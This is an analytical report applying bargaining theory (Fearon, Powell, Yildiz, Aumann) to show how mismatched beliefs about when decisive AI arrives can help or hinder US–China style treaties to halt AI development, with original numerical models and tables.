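# Mismatched beliefs about AI timelines between states as an obstacle to agreement

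## How states bargain, and what an AI timeline has to do with it

An AI timeline is a belief about when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. States that negotiate over advanced AI may hold very different timelines. Bargaining theory, which studies how parties with opposed interests reach agreements, can help identify when such a difference makes agreement harder.

Suppose that two governments are discussing a five-year limit on AI development. Officials in one expect decisive AI, meaning AI that would give the state holding it a large and lasting advantage over its rivals, in about three years, while officials in the other expect it in three decades or more. Both groups have read the same papers and tried the same commercial models. The first government believes the limit would cover the years that will settle the balance of power. The second believes it would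 slow a useful industry in exchange for some protection against an event that is probably much more than five years away. The talks could go badly even if both governments are honest and willing to compromise. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, noted in 2026 that the United States and China had renewed an official dialogue on AI, so the problem is a practical one for them.

An agreement could be as modest as a promise to warn the other side when an AI system causes a serious accident. It could also be far more intrusive, with caps on the training of new models and foreign inspectors to check them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty of the intrusive kind. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards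 superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people across most cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. The parties would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Some existing models exceed that limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly four times as many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors in the data centre, and either could refuse. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The treaty would also stop some research, because better methods can produce the same capability with fewer operations.

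The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. Under the first article of their proposed agreement, the parties stop well short of superintelligence because nobody knows when further progress would produce it. Both states would therefore have to make sacrifices immediately, whatever they believe about the date, and a government that thinks the danger is remote would have the most reason to question what those sacrifices are for.

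### Why a costly conflict leaves room for a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight, given that wars are costly and both sides know it beforehand. They could adopt whatever settlement a war would produce without fighting, and keep what the war would have destroyed.

In his model, states A and B dispute something worth 1 to whoever gets all of it, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. War costs them cA and cB respectively, in the same units. A can therefore expect p − cA on average from a war. This is A's reservation value, the least it will accept in an agreement, because it expects to get that much without one. By the same reasoning, B's reservation value is 1 − p − cB.

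Suppose a settlement gives A the share x and B the rest. A prefers this to war if x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which means that x is less than p + cB. Both therefore prefer any share between p − cA and p + cB to war. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is cA + cB, the sum of the two sides' costs of fighting. The width doesn't depend on p, so a shift in military strength moves the range without making it wider or narrower.

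Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 1, and war would cost A 0.10 and B 0.15. A will then accept no less than 0.50, and B no less than 0.25. Any deal that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75 leaves both better off than war would, and the width of that range, 0.25, is the sum of the two costs. In Fearon's own illustration, two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. The gamble is worth $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each between $31 and $69.

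The result rests on three assumptions. First, both states understand that p has some true value, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, neither state prefers a coin toss for the whole prize to a guaranteed half. Third, the prize can be divided finely enough for some division to fall inside the range.

Differing estimates rule out a deal only when the disagreement is larger than the costs of conflict. If both sides in the $100 game are certain of victory, each values the gamble at $80, and no split of $100 gives both players $80. If each puts its own chance at 60 per cent, each wants at least $40, which leaves $20 to bargain over. At 70 per cent, each wants at least $50, which leaves nothing.

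### Why states fail to find the deal

If a range nearly always exists, something must keep states from settling inside it. Fearon finds two main explanations.

The first is private information, something one side knows and the other does not, together with a motive to misrepresent it. Governments know more than their rivals do about their own forces and how much they would endure. They could share this knowledge and settle, but a state that looks strong and determined gets better terms. A weak state therefore has reason to make the same claims as a strong one, and the listener learns nothing from either. When Fearon added a round of free announcements to his model, the risk of war did not change. His historical case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a 50 percent chance, provided that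 it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to far more than 100 percent, in large part because Japan had better intelligence about both armies. Japan could not resolve the disagreement by sharing what it knew, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder. The owner of an unreleased AI model is in a similar position.

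The second explanation is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise to keep a deal once its interests or power change. A rising state might promise to stay moderate later in return for peace now, but no court can enforce the promise, so its declining rival may prefer to fight while it still can. This can happen even when the two agree on who is stronger and by how much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points to the same danger in AI, where a race could raise fears of a shift in the balance of power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) addresses whether the United States could credibly promise not to exploit a decisive lead.

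A third possibility, which Fearon finds logically sound but less convincing, is that some prizes cannot be divided. Only one prince could sit on the throne of Spain, and a quarrel over which one led to the Franco-Prussian War. Yet states can usually compensate the loser with money or concessions on another issue, and in principle they could even take turns. When they do not, the reason tends to be domestic politics and custom.

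Fearon deliberately leaves plain disagreement out of these explanations. He considers three reasons why two governments might expect different outcomes from the same war: emotion may bias their judgement, the world may be so complicated that competent analysts reach different conclusions, or one government may know something the other does not. He argues that only the last can apply to fully rational states. He draws on the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should reach the same estimate of its probability. The mathematician Robert Aumann had drawn a stronger conclusion, that two such agents cannot "agree to disagree" by keeping different estimates once each knows the other's.

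By that standard, the two governments in the opening example should not disagree for long unless one is hiding something or at least one is reasoning imperfectly. But Aumann assumed that the parties share a prior, the probability from which each starts before it weighs new evidence, and it is hard to say what would give two governments the same prior about a technology without precedent. If their priors differ, they can study the same evidence, know each other's view and still disagree. Fearon's list of rational causes does not include such open disagreement. In his closing pages, however, he wrote that he knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis took a rival's firmness as a sign that they themselves were less likely to win. He also allowed that honest differences in coping with complexity might matter more than secrets about military strength. It is an open question whether that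 is also true of AI timelines and, if so, what follows for an agreement.

### From fighting to racing

The model applies to AI if racing replaces fighting. The prize becomes the advantage that decisive AI would bring, p becomes A's chance of getting there first, and a state's reservation value becomes what it expects from an unrestricted race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the problem in nearly this way: an agreement preserves the rough balance of power, while a race gives each side some chance of winning and exposes both to a significant risk of catastrophe. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence would cause great-power conflict and that even the winner would substantially risk its own survival. If both governments believed this, the bargaining range would be wide.

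*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, models two countries racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at a faster pace that neglects safety. Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent, and that coming first is worth 80 units more than coming second. The expected gain from accelerating is then 16 units, but if either country accelerates, both suffer some harm. If that harm is 10 units, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If it is 20 units, restraint by both becomes stable, provided that each trusts the other to choose it.

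Treating an AI race like a war is imprecise in several ways, and one concerns a central assumption of Fearon's model, that conflict has positive costs. Wars fit this assumption because they destroy things. An AI race also produces medicines, software and tax revenue, and a government may believe that the benefits of fast development outweigh its dangers. Its cost of racing is then negative. If cA + cB is zero or less, no bargain can leave both states better off than racing would, even if they agree about every fact. A failure to reach an AI agreement is therefore weak evidence that the states disagree about timelines, since both may simply prefer to race.

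A state that yields to a threat of war avoids the fighting, but a state that drops out of an AI race is still exposed to an accident in its rival's laboratories. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the loss of control over superintelligence as a harm shared by all states, and allows that harm to exceed anything the winner could gain. Once governments perceive it as great enough, each serves its own interests best by pausing.

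The model assumes two governments that each decide as one person would, but private companies do much of the actual racing, and no declaration marks the start of a race. It is also unclear how much a state would gain by winning. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A country that can still destroy its rival's cities is hard to invade or coerce, whoever gets AGI first.

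The war model also leaves out timing, which matters most here. Fearon's p is a belief about who wins, whereas a timeline is a belief about when there will be something to win. A timeline affects the reservation value in several ways. An early date makes the prize worth more today and favours whoever leads now, because the follower has less time to catch up. An early date also leaves fewer years to make the systems safe, which raises the expected harm from racing for everybody. Because these effects conflict, a government that brings its forecast forward by ten years may become more or less willing to accept limits, depending on whether it leads and how much it fears an accident.

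### Timelines are probabilities

People tend to state timelines as dates, but a date alone doesn't show which event they are forecasting. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the policy researcher Miles Brundage forecasts AI capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027, while Karl Mueller, a political scientist, does not expect AGI before the 2030s. They may disagree less than these dates suggest, because Mueller's definition of AGI also requires that the system can improve itself. Scher and colleagues cite forecasts from 2028 to 2033 for another threshold, the automation of AI research. None of these events is the same as decisive AI. Mueller adds that the risk of conflict depends less on the true rate of progress than on what leaders believe about it.

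A single date also leaves out the uncertainty around it, since few people who say "2030" are certain of that year. A timeline is best given as a set of probabilities over years. Suppose the first government in the opening example believes that decisive AI, if it has not yet arrived, has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, and the second puts that chance at 2 per cent.

| Chance that decisive AI arrives within | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 35 years |
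|---|---|---|---|---|
| First government (20 per cent a year) | 67% | 89% | 99% | over 99% |
| Second government (2 per cent a year) | 10% | 18% | 33% | 51% |

The second government's median date for decisive AI is more than three decades away, but it still gives a one-in-ten chance that decisive AI will arrive within five years. Many people would insure a house against a smaller risk. A five-year limit is therefore still worth something to a government that thinks decisive AI is "decades away", though it will give up less to get one.

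Waiting does little to settle the disagreement either. Suppose an observer initially finds the two forecasts equally credible, and five years pass without decisive AI. The first government had given this outcome a 33 per cent chance and the second 90 per cent, so the observer should now put about 73 per cent on the second forecast, which still leaves about 27 per cent on the first. Intermediate results, such as a system that does the work of a research team, can provide stronger evidence sooner if both sides have agreed beforehand on what those results would mean.

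The yearly chance also has a direct effect on cooperation. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the race run over many rounds, each with a fixed chance h that AGI arrives, and let both countries earn something from ordinary progress in the meantime. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, joint restraint holds when

h/(1 − h) × (gain from accelerating − shared cost) < interim advantage of restraint.

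The earlier example has a gain of 16 and a shared cost of 10. If each round is a year, then at 20 per cent a year restraint must be worth at least 1.5 units a year more than accelerating alone. At 2 per cent, it need be worth only 0.12 units more. A distant date thus makes the advantage restraint needs roughly twelve times smaller, as long as the gain from accelerating exceeds the shared cost. If the shared cost is 20, it exceeds the gain, and a near date strengthens restraint instead. But Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same information and beliefs, so their result leaves open what happens when one expects AGI soon and the other expects it late.

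There are four main views on how different AI timelines affect bargaining between two states. One is that they shrink the bargaining range, and that a large enough gap closes it, because each state may expect to do better without a deal than the other thinks possible. Another is that the gap is mostly a distraction, since secrecy and unenforceable promises would block an agreement even between states with identical forecasts. A third, more hopeful view is that the gap can help the states reach a deal, because a state that thinks an event is unlikely can promise a lot if it happens, expecting that it probably won't have to deliver, to a partner who values the promise highly. The fourth is that AI will never cross a decisive threshold, so the two governments are disagreeing about when something will happen that never will.

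## The view that different timelines shrink the room for agreement

Two governments with different AI timelines could fail to agree on a treaty even if they had told each other everything they know about AI, including what their unreleased models can do, and inspectors would catch any breach immediately. Those conditions would remove secrets and unenforceable promises, the main obstacles in Fearon's account. But each government would still compare the treaty with the future it expects without one, and a government that expects decisive AI within a few years expects a very different future from one that doesn't.

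### A model with two timelines

The small model below is original to this report. It takes Fearon's bargaining range and adds a disagreement about when decisive AI will arrive.

States A and B are discussing a treaty that would halt work on decisive AI for a fixed term. They dispute a prize worth 1, which stands for everything that depends on the balance of power between them. Without a treaty, they race. A then ends up with a share s of the prize if decisive AI does not arrive during the term, and a share p on average if it does. Both governments accept these figures, and p is larger than s, so both think decisive AI would favour A, perhaps because A's laboratories lead. Racing costs A cA and B cB. The states disagree only about the timeline. A puts the probability that decisive AI arrives within the term at qA, and B puts it at qB. Each knows the other's estimate but keeps its own.

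A expects a race to give it s + qA(p − s) − cA, and it will accept nothing less in a treaty. B expects A's share in a race to be s + qB(p − s). Since B also wants to avoid its own cost of racing, it will concede up to s + qB(p − s) + cB. The bargaining range lies between these two amounts, and its width is

cA + cB − (qA − qB)(p − s).

The first two terms are Fearon's range. The mismatch reduces that range by the last term, which is the gap between the two probabilities multiplied by what A stands to gain.

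Suppose that state A would get 0.55 of the prize without decisive AI and 0.8 with it, and that racing reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. If A puts the chance of decisive AI at 60 per cent and state B puts it at 10 per cent, A will accept no less than 0.65 and B will concede no more than 0.625, so no treaty satisfies both. If B raises its estimate to 30 per cent, it will concede up to 0.675, and both would accept a treaty that gives A between 0.65 and 0.675.

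| A's probability | B's probability | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.65 | 0.625 | none |
| 60% | 30% | 0.65 | 0.675 | 0.025 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.525 | 0.625 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 60% | 0.525 | 0.75 | 0.225 |

In the failed negotiation, B thinks a race would leave A with only 0.525 after costs. A's demand for 0.65 therefore looks like greed or a bluff to B, even though A is asking for the amount it expects to get from a race.

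The last row swaps the two governments' beliefs from the first. Their timelines are just as far apart, but the range is now more than twice as wide as it would be if they agreed. A would gain from decisive AI but doubts that it is coming, so it gives up little by promising to stop. B would lose from it and thinks it likely, so it will concede a lot to prevent it. A mismatch therefore narrows the range only when the side that expects decisive AI sooner also expects to gain from it. If only one state expects a breakthrough soon, agreement is easier when that state is behind than when it is leading.

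Even a harmful mismatch prevents a deal only if it is large. With these numbers, the two probabilities must differ by more than 40 percentage points, which is the combined loss from racing (0.10) divided by A's gain from decisive AI (0.25). If the gain were twice as large, the threshold would be 20 points. The two governments that put the yearly chance of decisive AI at 20 per cent and 2 per cent differ by more than 57 points over a five-year term, so they would fail to agree if A were the one with the 20 per cent estimate.

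A one-year treaty would also fail if each side's losses from racing build up evenly, by 0.01 a year. The two sides are only 18 points apart over a single year, but the shorter treaty would also save them less. It would save the pair 0.02 in total, while the mismatch would take away 0.045.

Agreement on a date does not guarantee a deal either. Suppose that B also expects its own laboratories to do well, and thinks that decisive AI would leave A with 0.5 of the prize on average, while A still expects 0.8. If both governments put the chance of decisive AI at 10 per cent, this disagreement has little effect, and any share for A between 0.525 and 0.595 suits both. If both put it at 60 per cent, A wants at least 0.65 and B will concede no more than 0.57, so no share suits both. Two rivals who are each confident in their own laboratories would therefore find it harder to agree if both came to expect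 decisive AI soon.

The model ignores everything after the treaty expires, which may make the mismatch look more harmful than it is. If A could keep its lead through the halt and then build decisive AI anyway, the treaty would only delay A's gain, and the gain in the formula should be reduced to what A loses by waiting. But if A fears that its rival would use the halt to catch up, A stands to lose most of the gain, and the numbers above are about right.

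### Adding a shared danger

The analysis so far has treated decisive AI only as a prize, but it may also bring the shared harm that Roussel and colleagues describe. Let d be the average loss, as a fraction of the prize's value, that each side would suffer if decisive AI arrived in an unrestricted race. For instance, d is 0.1 if each side has a one-in-ten chance of losing something worth as much as the prize.

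Each government weighs this loss by its own timeline. A's reservation value falls by qA × d and B's falls by qB × d, so the width of the range becomes

cA + cB + (qA + qB)d − (qA − qB)(p − s).

In the earlier case, A says 60 per cent, B says 10 per cent and no deal is possible. With d at 0.1, A will accept as little as 0.59 and B will concede up to 0.635, so they can settle. Any d above about 0.036 is enough. At 0.1, the danger lowers A's demand by 0.06 but raises B's best offer by only 0.01, because B thinks the event that would cause the harm is unlikely to happen during the term.

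As long as the danger d is smaller than A's gain of 0.25, an earlier forecast leads A to ask for more. Once d is larger than that, an earlier forecast leads A to ask for less, because A itself would then rather avoid decisive AI. At d = 0.3, A will accept 0.47, which is less than the 0.55 it would have if decisive AI never came. The range is then 0.185 wide, compared with 0.16 if both governments held B's late timeline and 0.46 if both held A's early one. B's scepticism still narrows the range, but it no longer prevents a deal. It strengthens B's bargaining position, since B can demand concessions for helping to avert something that it does not much fear.

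All of this assumes that the two states agree about how dangerous decisive AI would be. If only B takes the danger seriously, its fear is the only one that could lead to an agreement, and B gives that fear less weight because it expects decisive AI late. B would have to put d above 0.25, seven times the earlier threshold, for a bargaining range to exist. This view is therefore strongest where the leading state expects decisive AI soon and sees it mostly as an opportunity.

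### Waiting for the other side to come round

Governments can negotiate for years, and their beliefs may change in that time. In *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (2003), the economist Muhamet Yildiz studied what happens when two parties openly hold incompatible beliefs about their bargaining power and can keep making offers.

In his simplest example, two people are dividing a dollar that will be worth, say, 90 cents tomorrow and nothing after that. Whoever makes the offer tomorrow can take the whole sum, because the other person would otherwise get nothing. Each is certain of being the one who makes that offer, and each knows that the other is equally certain. Both therefore want at least 90 cents today, and since one dollar can't cover that, they wait, as both knew they would. Economists have used the same reasoning since the early 1970s to explain why people go to trial when a settlement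 would be cheaper.

Surprisingly, the paper finds that this result tends to disappear when the bargaining can go on for longer. Suppose there are four days and the dollar loses 40 per cent of its value each day, while each person remains certain of making every remaining offer. If they reach the third day, they will not settle, since each is sure of taking everything on the fourth. Refusing a deal on the second day therefore means waiting two days for a dollar that will be worth only 36 per cent of its second-day value. Whoever makes the offer on the second day can give the other person 36 per cent and keep 64. Each person expects to get that 64 per cent, but on the first day it is worth only about 38 cents. This is less than half a dollar, so they can settle at once. Yildiz proves more generally that if both sides know their optimism will last long enough, they agree immediately, because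 they have too little to gain in later rounds to make waiting worthwhile.

Yildiz limits this result to optimism about what a party will get in a later agreement. It would badly weaken the view that different timelines prevent agreement if it also covered optimism about an outside option, which a party can take without the other's consent. In his example, each side is sure that it will soon have an outside option worth more than half the prize, even after allowing for the wait, and they fail to agree at the start however long the bargaining could last. Winning a race to decisive AI is such an option. If A expects to get 0.65 by racing, B's stubbornness does not lower that figure, because A does not need B's permission to race.

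Delay can also arise when a range does exist. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz models two parties who have no secrets from each other and learn from events as they bargain. Each believes it has the stronger position, so it expects that events will probably show this. If the other side is open to evidence, it seems worthwhile to wait for the evidence and then settle on better terms. The other side reasons the same way but expects the opposite evidence, so both wait, even though both know of a deal available today that each would prefer to waiting.

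In Yildiz's model, the parties settle at a time both could have worked out at the start. It comes when their learning slows, well before their beliefs converge. Yildiz gives simple limits for this time. Suppose that each side begins 75 per cent sure that it will make any given offer, so that the two probabilities add up to 150 per cent, an excess of 50 points. Suppose also that this excess would halve in two years as evidence comes in, and that both sides discount the future at 5 per cent a year. They will settle between about seven months and two and a half years after the talks begin, with at least 22 of the 50 points of disagreement remaining. More patient parties wait longer, and at a discount rate of 1 per cent they would settle after between about four and eight years. If their beliefs were so firm that the excess would take ten years or more to halve, parties discounting at 5 per cent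 would settle at once, because neither would have any hope of persuading the other.

AI timelines seem well suited to this kind of waiting, since new models appear every few months and each provides evidence. In the second row of the table, A's estimate is 60 per cent, B's is 30 per cent, and both would prefer a deal giving A any share between 0.65 and 0.675 to racing. But A expects the next models to raise B's estimate to 60 per cent, at which point B would concede 0.75. B expects a few disappointing years to lower A's estimate to 30 per cent, at which point A would accept 0.575. Each therefore has a reason to turn down a deal that it prefers to racing. Yildiz's formal model concerns who gets to make offers, so it doesn't describe this case exactly. But he writes that the same forces operate when a single event will decide the parties' bargaining power, provided that the uncertainty about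 it resolves gradually.

Firm beliefs preserve the gap between states that have no mutually acceptable terms, while beliefs that change too easily give both sides a reason to put off signing even when such terms exist. Deadlines offer only limited help. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2011) reports that optimistic parties with a deadline close by tend to settle just before it. But if the deadline is the arrival of decisive AI, the two governments disagree about when that is, and the more sceptical one will think plenty of time is left when the other thinks there is almost none.

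The evidence that optimism causes real negotiations to fail is mixed. Yildiz cites surveys, experiments and field data in which bargainers were often too optimistic, but also a study of labour disputes by Henry Farber and Max Bazerman, who concluded that optimism could not explain how often the parties settled before arbitration. None of this work concerns governments or AI, so it shows at most that the mechanism is plausible.

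### Can rational governments disagree openly?

The argument depends on two governments knowing each other's forecasts and still keeping their own. Aumann's theorem, from *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), rules this out for rational parties with a shared prior, but only if their estimates are common knowledge. Each must know both estimates, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows that they know them, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their estimates and trust each other meet this condition.

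Aumann illustrates the idea with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each makes one private toss. The first gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, while the second gets tails and puts it at one third. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. If each made several tosses and neither knows how many the other made, one exchange may not bring them to agreement, since each may give more weight to his own tosses. But Aumann's result implies that if they keep exchanging revised numbers, the numbers will eventually match.

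If the result applied to governments, an honest conversation would bring A, at 60 per cent, and B, at 10 per cent, to the same number, because each would take the other's forecast as a sign that the other had seen something important. The first row of the table would then describe a misunderstanding that better diplomacy could clear up.

Aumann observed that people who respect one another's opinions still disagree heartily about probabilities, which might count against the assumption that they share a prior. He did not think this settled the matter, because each may suspect the other of systematic bias. That describes arguments about AI fairly well. A government that thinks its rival has been misled by the industry's marketing, or is refusing to face bad news, will not treat the rival's forecast as evidence about AI. Such suspicion leaves the disagreement in place whether or not the governments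 share a prior.

Political scientists have had a similar argument about war. Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, modelled two nations that bargain while they fight and that start with different priors about which would eventually win. In their model, later disputes are less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, objected to the use of different priors. They argued that saying nations fight because their priors differ is close to saying that they fight because they like to. They also argued that a difference in priors that comes from education, culture or experience is a difference in information, which a model with a shared prior can handle, and that it is hard to say what any other difference in priors would be.

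They also showed that a shared prior leaves more room for disagreement than people often assume. In one of their examples, two countries both think the first has a one-in-three chance of victory. Each considers three possibilities, only one of which is a victory for the first country, but their lists differ. Both then learn that a possibility that appears only on the second country's list is false. The second country now has two possibilities left and raises its estimate to a half, while the first stays at a third. A new AI model could divide two rational governments in the same way, even if they had the same prior.

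This defence doesn't extend to open disagreement because, as Fey and Ramsay acknowledge, the two countries' estimates would have to match if they became common knowledge. *Mutual Optimism and War*, a later article by Fey and Ramsay, uses a dice game to show how a willingness to fight can itself give information away. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. The higher number wins, but playing has a small cost and they play only if both agree. Alice might want to play with a four, but Bob will not agree unless he has at least a four, so she can at best tie. She should therefore hold out for a five. Bob reasons the same way, so a five is no longer good enough. Even a six can only tie with another six, which doesn't make up for the cost, so nobody plays.

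By analogy, a government that sees its rival eager to race ought to wonder what the rival knows. But unlike Alice, who can stop the game by declining, a government cannot stop its rival from racing. Slantchev and Tarar similarly argue in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that Fey and Ramsay's conclusion depends on letting one state impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. More importantly for timelines, Fey and Ramsay concede that war may be possible in their framework if the two sides have different priors that differences in information do not explain.

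Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, defended their assumption of different priors as a useful way to study how rational actors with divergent beliefs might settle a dispute during a war. Yildiz provides a more general defence in *Waiting to Persuade*. He argues that rationality requires a party to act consistently on its beliefs and revise them correctly, and that a shared prior is a separate assumption. He also explains how two rational parties could have lived in the same world and still start with very different beliefs. Experience reliably brings people's beliefs together when the range of possible evidence is narrow, as with coin tosses. When the evidence can take infinitely many forms, as it does over a lifetime, mathematicians have found that beliefs usually fail to merge.

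A forecast of decisive AI looks more like the second case than the first. Decisive AI has no precedent, so a forecaster must first choose what to compare it with. One official may extrapolate from recent growth in what models can do, while another may begin from electricity or the computer, which took decades to change the balance of power. Both choices are defensible before any evidence about AI comes in, and each determines how the official reads that evidence. Smith and Stam wrote of such differences in "how actors think the world works".

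The charge of tautology is harder to dismiss, though the two-timeline model answers part of it. If different beliefs were just another name for failure to agree, any difference would block a treaty. In the model, a difference blocks a treaty only if it is large compared with the cost of racing and the state with the earlier timeline also expects to gain. If that state expects to lose, talks should be easier. These predictions could be wrong, but checking them requires evidence of what each government believed before the talks began, and of whether it thought decisive AI would leave it better off. A diplomat's account of why the talks collapsed would not be enough, because a government that preferred to race could give a distant timeline as its excuse.

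## The view that secrecy and broken promises are the real obstacles

Suppose the two governments in the two-timeline model agreed that the chance of decisive AI during the term was 60 per cent. In the model, they would then have a bargaining range of 0.10, but they could still fail to sign an agreement. The model assumes that both would keep their promises and that inspectors would catch any breach at once. According to the second view, these assumptions leave out the main obstacles to an AI treaty, and closing the gap between the timelines would change little.

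### When power shifts faster than a deal can make up for it

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) models bargaining between two states that have no secrets from each other, so a failure to agree must have another cause. The states divide a benefit that arrives every year. Either can use force at any time to secure a share, but force destroys part of the benefit. One state is weak now but will soon be strong.

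To avoid a conflict, the rising state must give its rival at least as much as the rival could take by force today. It can hand over all of this year's benefit and promise a share of later benefits. But the rival knows that the rising state, once strong, will not settle for less than it could then take by force, so the rival will only believe a promise of what would be left over. If this year's benefit and the promise it believes add up to less than it could take by force now, the rival uses force while it can. Powell shows that this happens when the amount the rising state can secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received what it could get by fighting.

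When power shifts once and permanently, and both states care a great deal about the future, bargaining fails if the rising state's chance of victory jumps by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the benefit that a conflict would destroy. The limit is about 11 percentage points if conflict destroys a tenth of the benefit and 25 points if it destroys a fifth. If conflict destroys half, no jump is large enough to make bargaining fail.

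The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. A jump of 40 points in one year would exceed the limit of 25, but ten yearly steps of four points would not, because the rising state could compensate its rival a little at a time. Two governments could therefore agree on the year decisive AI will arrive and still disagree on the more important question of whether it will arrive suddenly.

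Powell also rejects Fearon's idea that an indivisible prize is a separate cause of war. If only one of two states can have a territory, they could draw lots for it, with the same odds of winning as in a war, and avoid the destruction of fighting. The obstacle is that the loser would have no reason to accept the result. Similarly, two governments could in principle draw lots for the right to build decisive AI first, but it is hard to imagine the loser closing its laboratories.

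Secrecy alone does not explain some conflicts well. Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the two sides usually knew each other's strength and resolve quite well. He also points to Britain in 1939, when the government grew surer that it could not satisfy Hitler as it learned more about his aims, and war became more likely as the uncertainty fell.

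### Two governments that both expect decisive AI next year

Suppose that states A and B share something worth 1 a year for ten years. Each would have an even chance of winning a conflict today, and a conflict would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Both are certain that A will have decisive AI from the second year and that this will raise A's chance of winning to 90 per cent. The example has two periods, the first year and the remaining nine.

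If B attacks in the first year, A and B can each expect half of what the conflict leaves, which is 4 out of the original 10. An even split would give each of them 5, so both would prefer it to fighting.

But A cannot credibly promise to keep to an even split. From the second year it could secure 0.72 a year by force, which leaves B with at most 0.28 a year, or 2.52 over the nine years. Even if A hands over everything in the first year, B gets at most 3.52 in total. B therefore attacks, even though the two governments agree about the date, the technology and each other's strength. In Powell's terms, the amount A can secure by force rises from 4 to 6.48, and this increase of 2.48 is larger than the surplus of 2.

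In this case, the governments are uncertain whether decisive AI will arrive next year. If it does not, the two sides remain equally likely to win a conflict for the rest of the ten years. The table shows the most that A could credibly offer B, as B would value it.

| A's probability for next year | B's probability for next year | Most A can credibly offer B | What B expects from attacking | Result |
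|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 3.81 | 4 | B attacks |
| 90% | 10% | 6.11 | 4 | a deal is possible |
| 10% | 10% | 6.11 | 4 | a deal is possible |
| 10% | 90% | 3.81 | 4 | B attacks |

In the first row, B attacks because both states expect decisive AI soon, while in the second a large mismatch in their timelines prevents an attack. B's decision depends only on its own forecast. If B is sceptical that decisive AI is close, it sees little reason to fear next year and leaves A alone. If A then persuaded B that decisive AI was almost here, the gap between their timelines would close and B would attack.

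In the two-timeline model, an early forecast by A and a late one by B blocked a treaty, but in Powell's setting the same forecasts keep the peace. A treaty to halt AI requires B to make concessions to prevent something it doubts will happen. In Powell's setting, B only has to refrain from attacking, and its doubts make that easy.

*Demonstrating Restraint* similarly argues that an American promise not to threaten other states' survival is hardest to believe when everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain overwhelming power from AI. The gains from breaking the promise could then far exceed any penalty that looks large today, and the officials who made it might be replaced or change their minds. In practice, rivals may doubt that such power is possible, that the United States is close to it, or that it would use that power against them. A rival that gave each of these an even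 chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the overall danger at only one in eight.

### How likely is an attack?

The example makes an attack look more likely than it probably is. With these numbers, B attacks only if it puts the chance of decisive AI next year above 83 per cent, and few governments are likely to be that sure.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied the theory of preventive war to AGI and judged such a war unlikely in absolute terms. They found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The state with the monopoly is the declining power, since its advantage will disappear when the rival catches up.

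Nuclear weapons are one reason to think the probability low, and Fearon's argument that AGI would not free any state from nuclear retaliation strengthens that reason. If a war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, no shift in power satisfies Powell's condition. But a state can also sabotage a data centre, which destroys much less. If a conflict destroyed a tenth of the benefit in the example instead of a fifth, B would attack at any probability above about 45 per cent. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models the United States and China in a single round of play and finds that they sabotage each other, although cooperation would give the highest economic growth. Adding possible pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse, but adding shared dangers that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

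A government that doesn't believe a promise can respond by racing or by sabotage, and either would be enough to prevent a treaty. The case for this view therefore does not depend on war being likely.

### A longer future helps enforcement and hardens bargaining

A short shared timeline may make promises worthless, but a long one can also obstruct agreement. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) argues that states that expect to deal with each other for decades have more to lose by cheating, but also more to gain by holding out for better terms.

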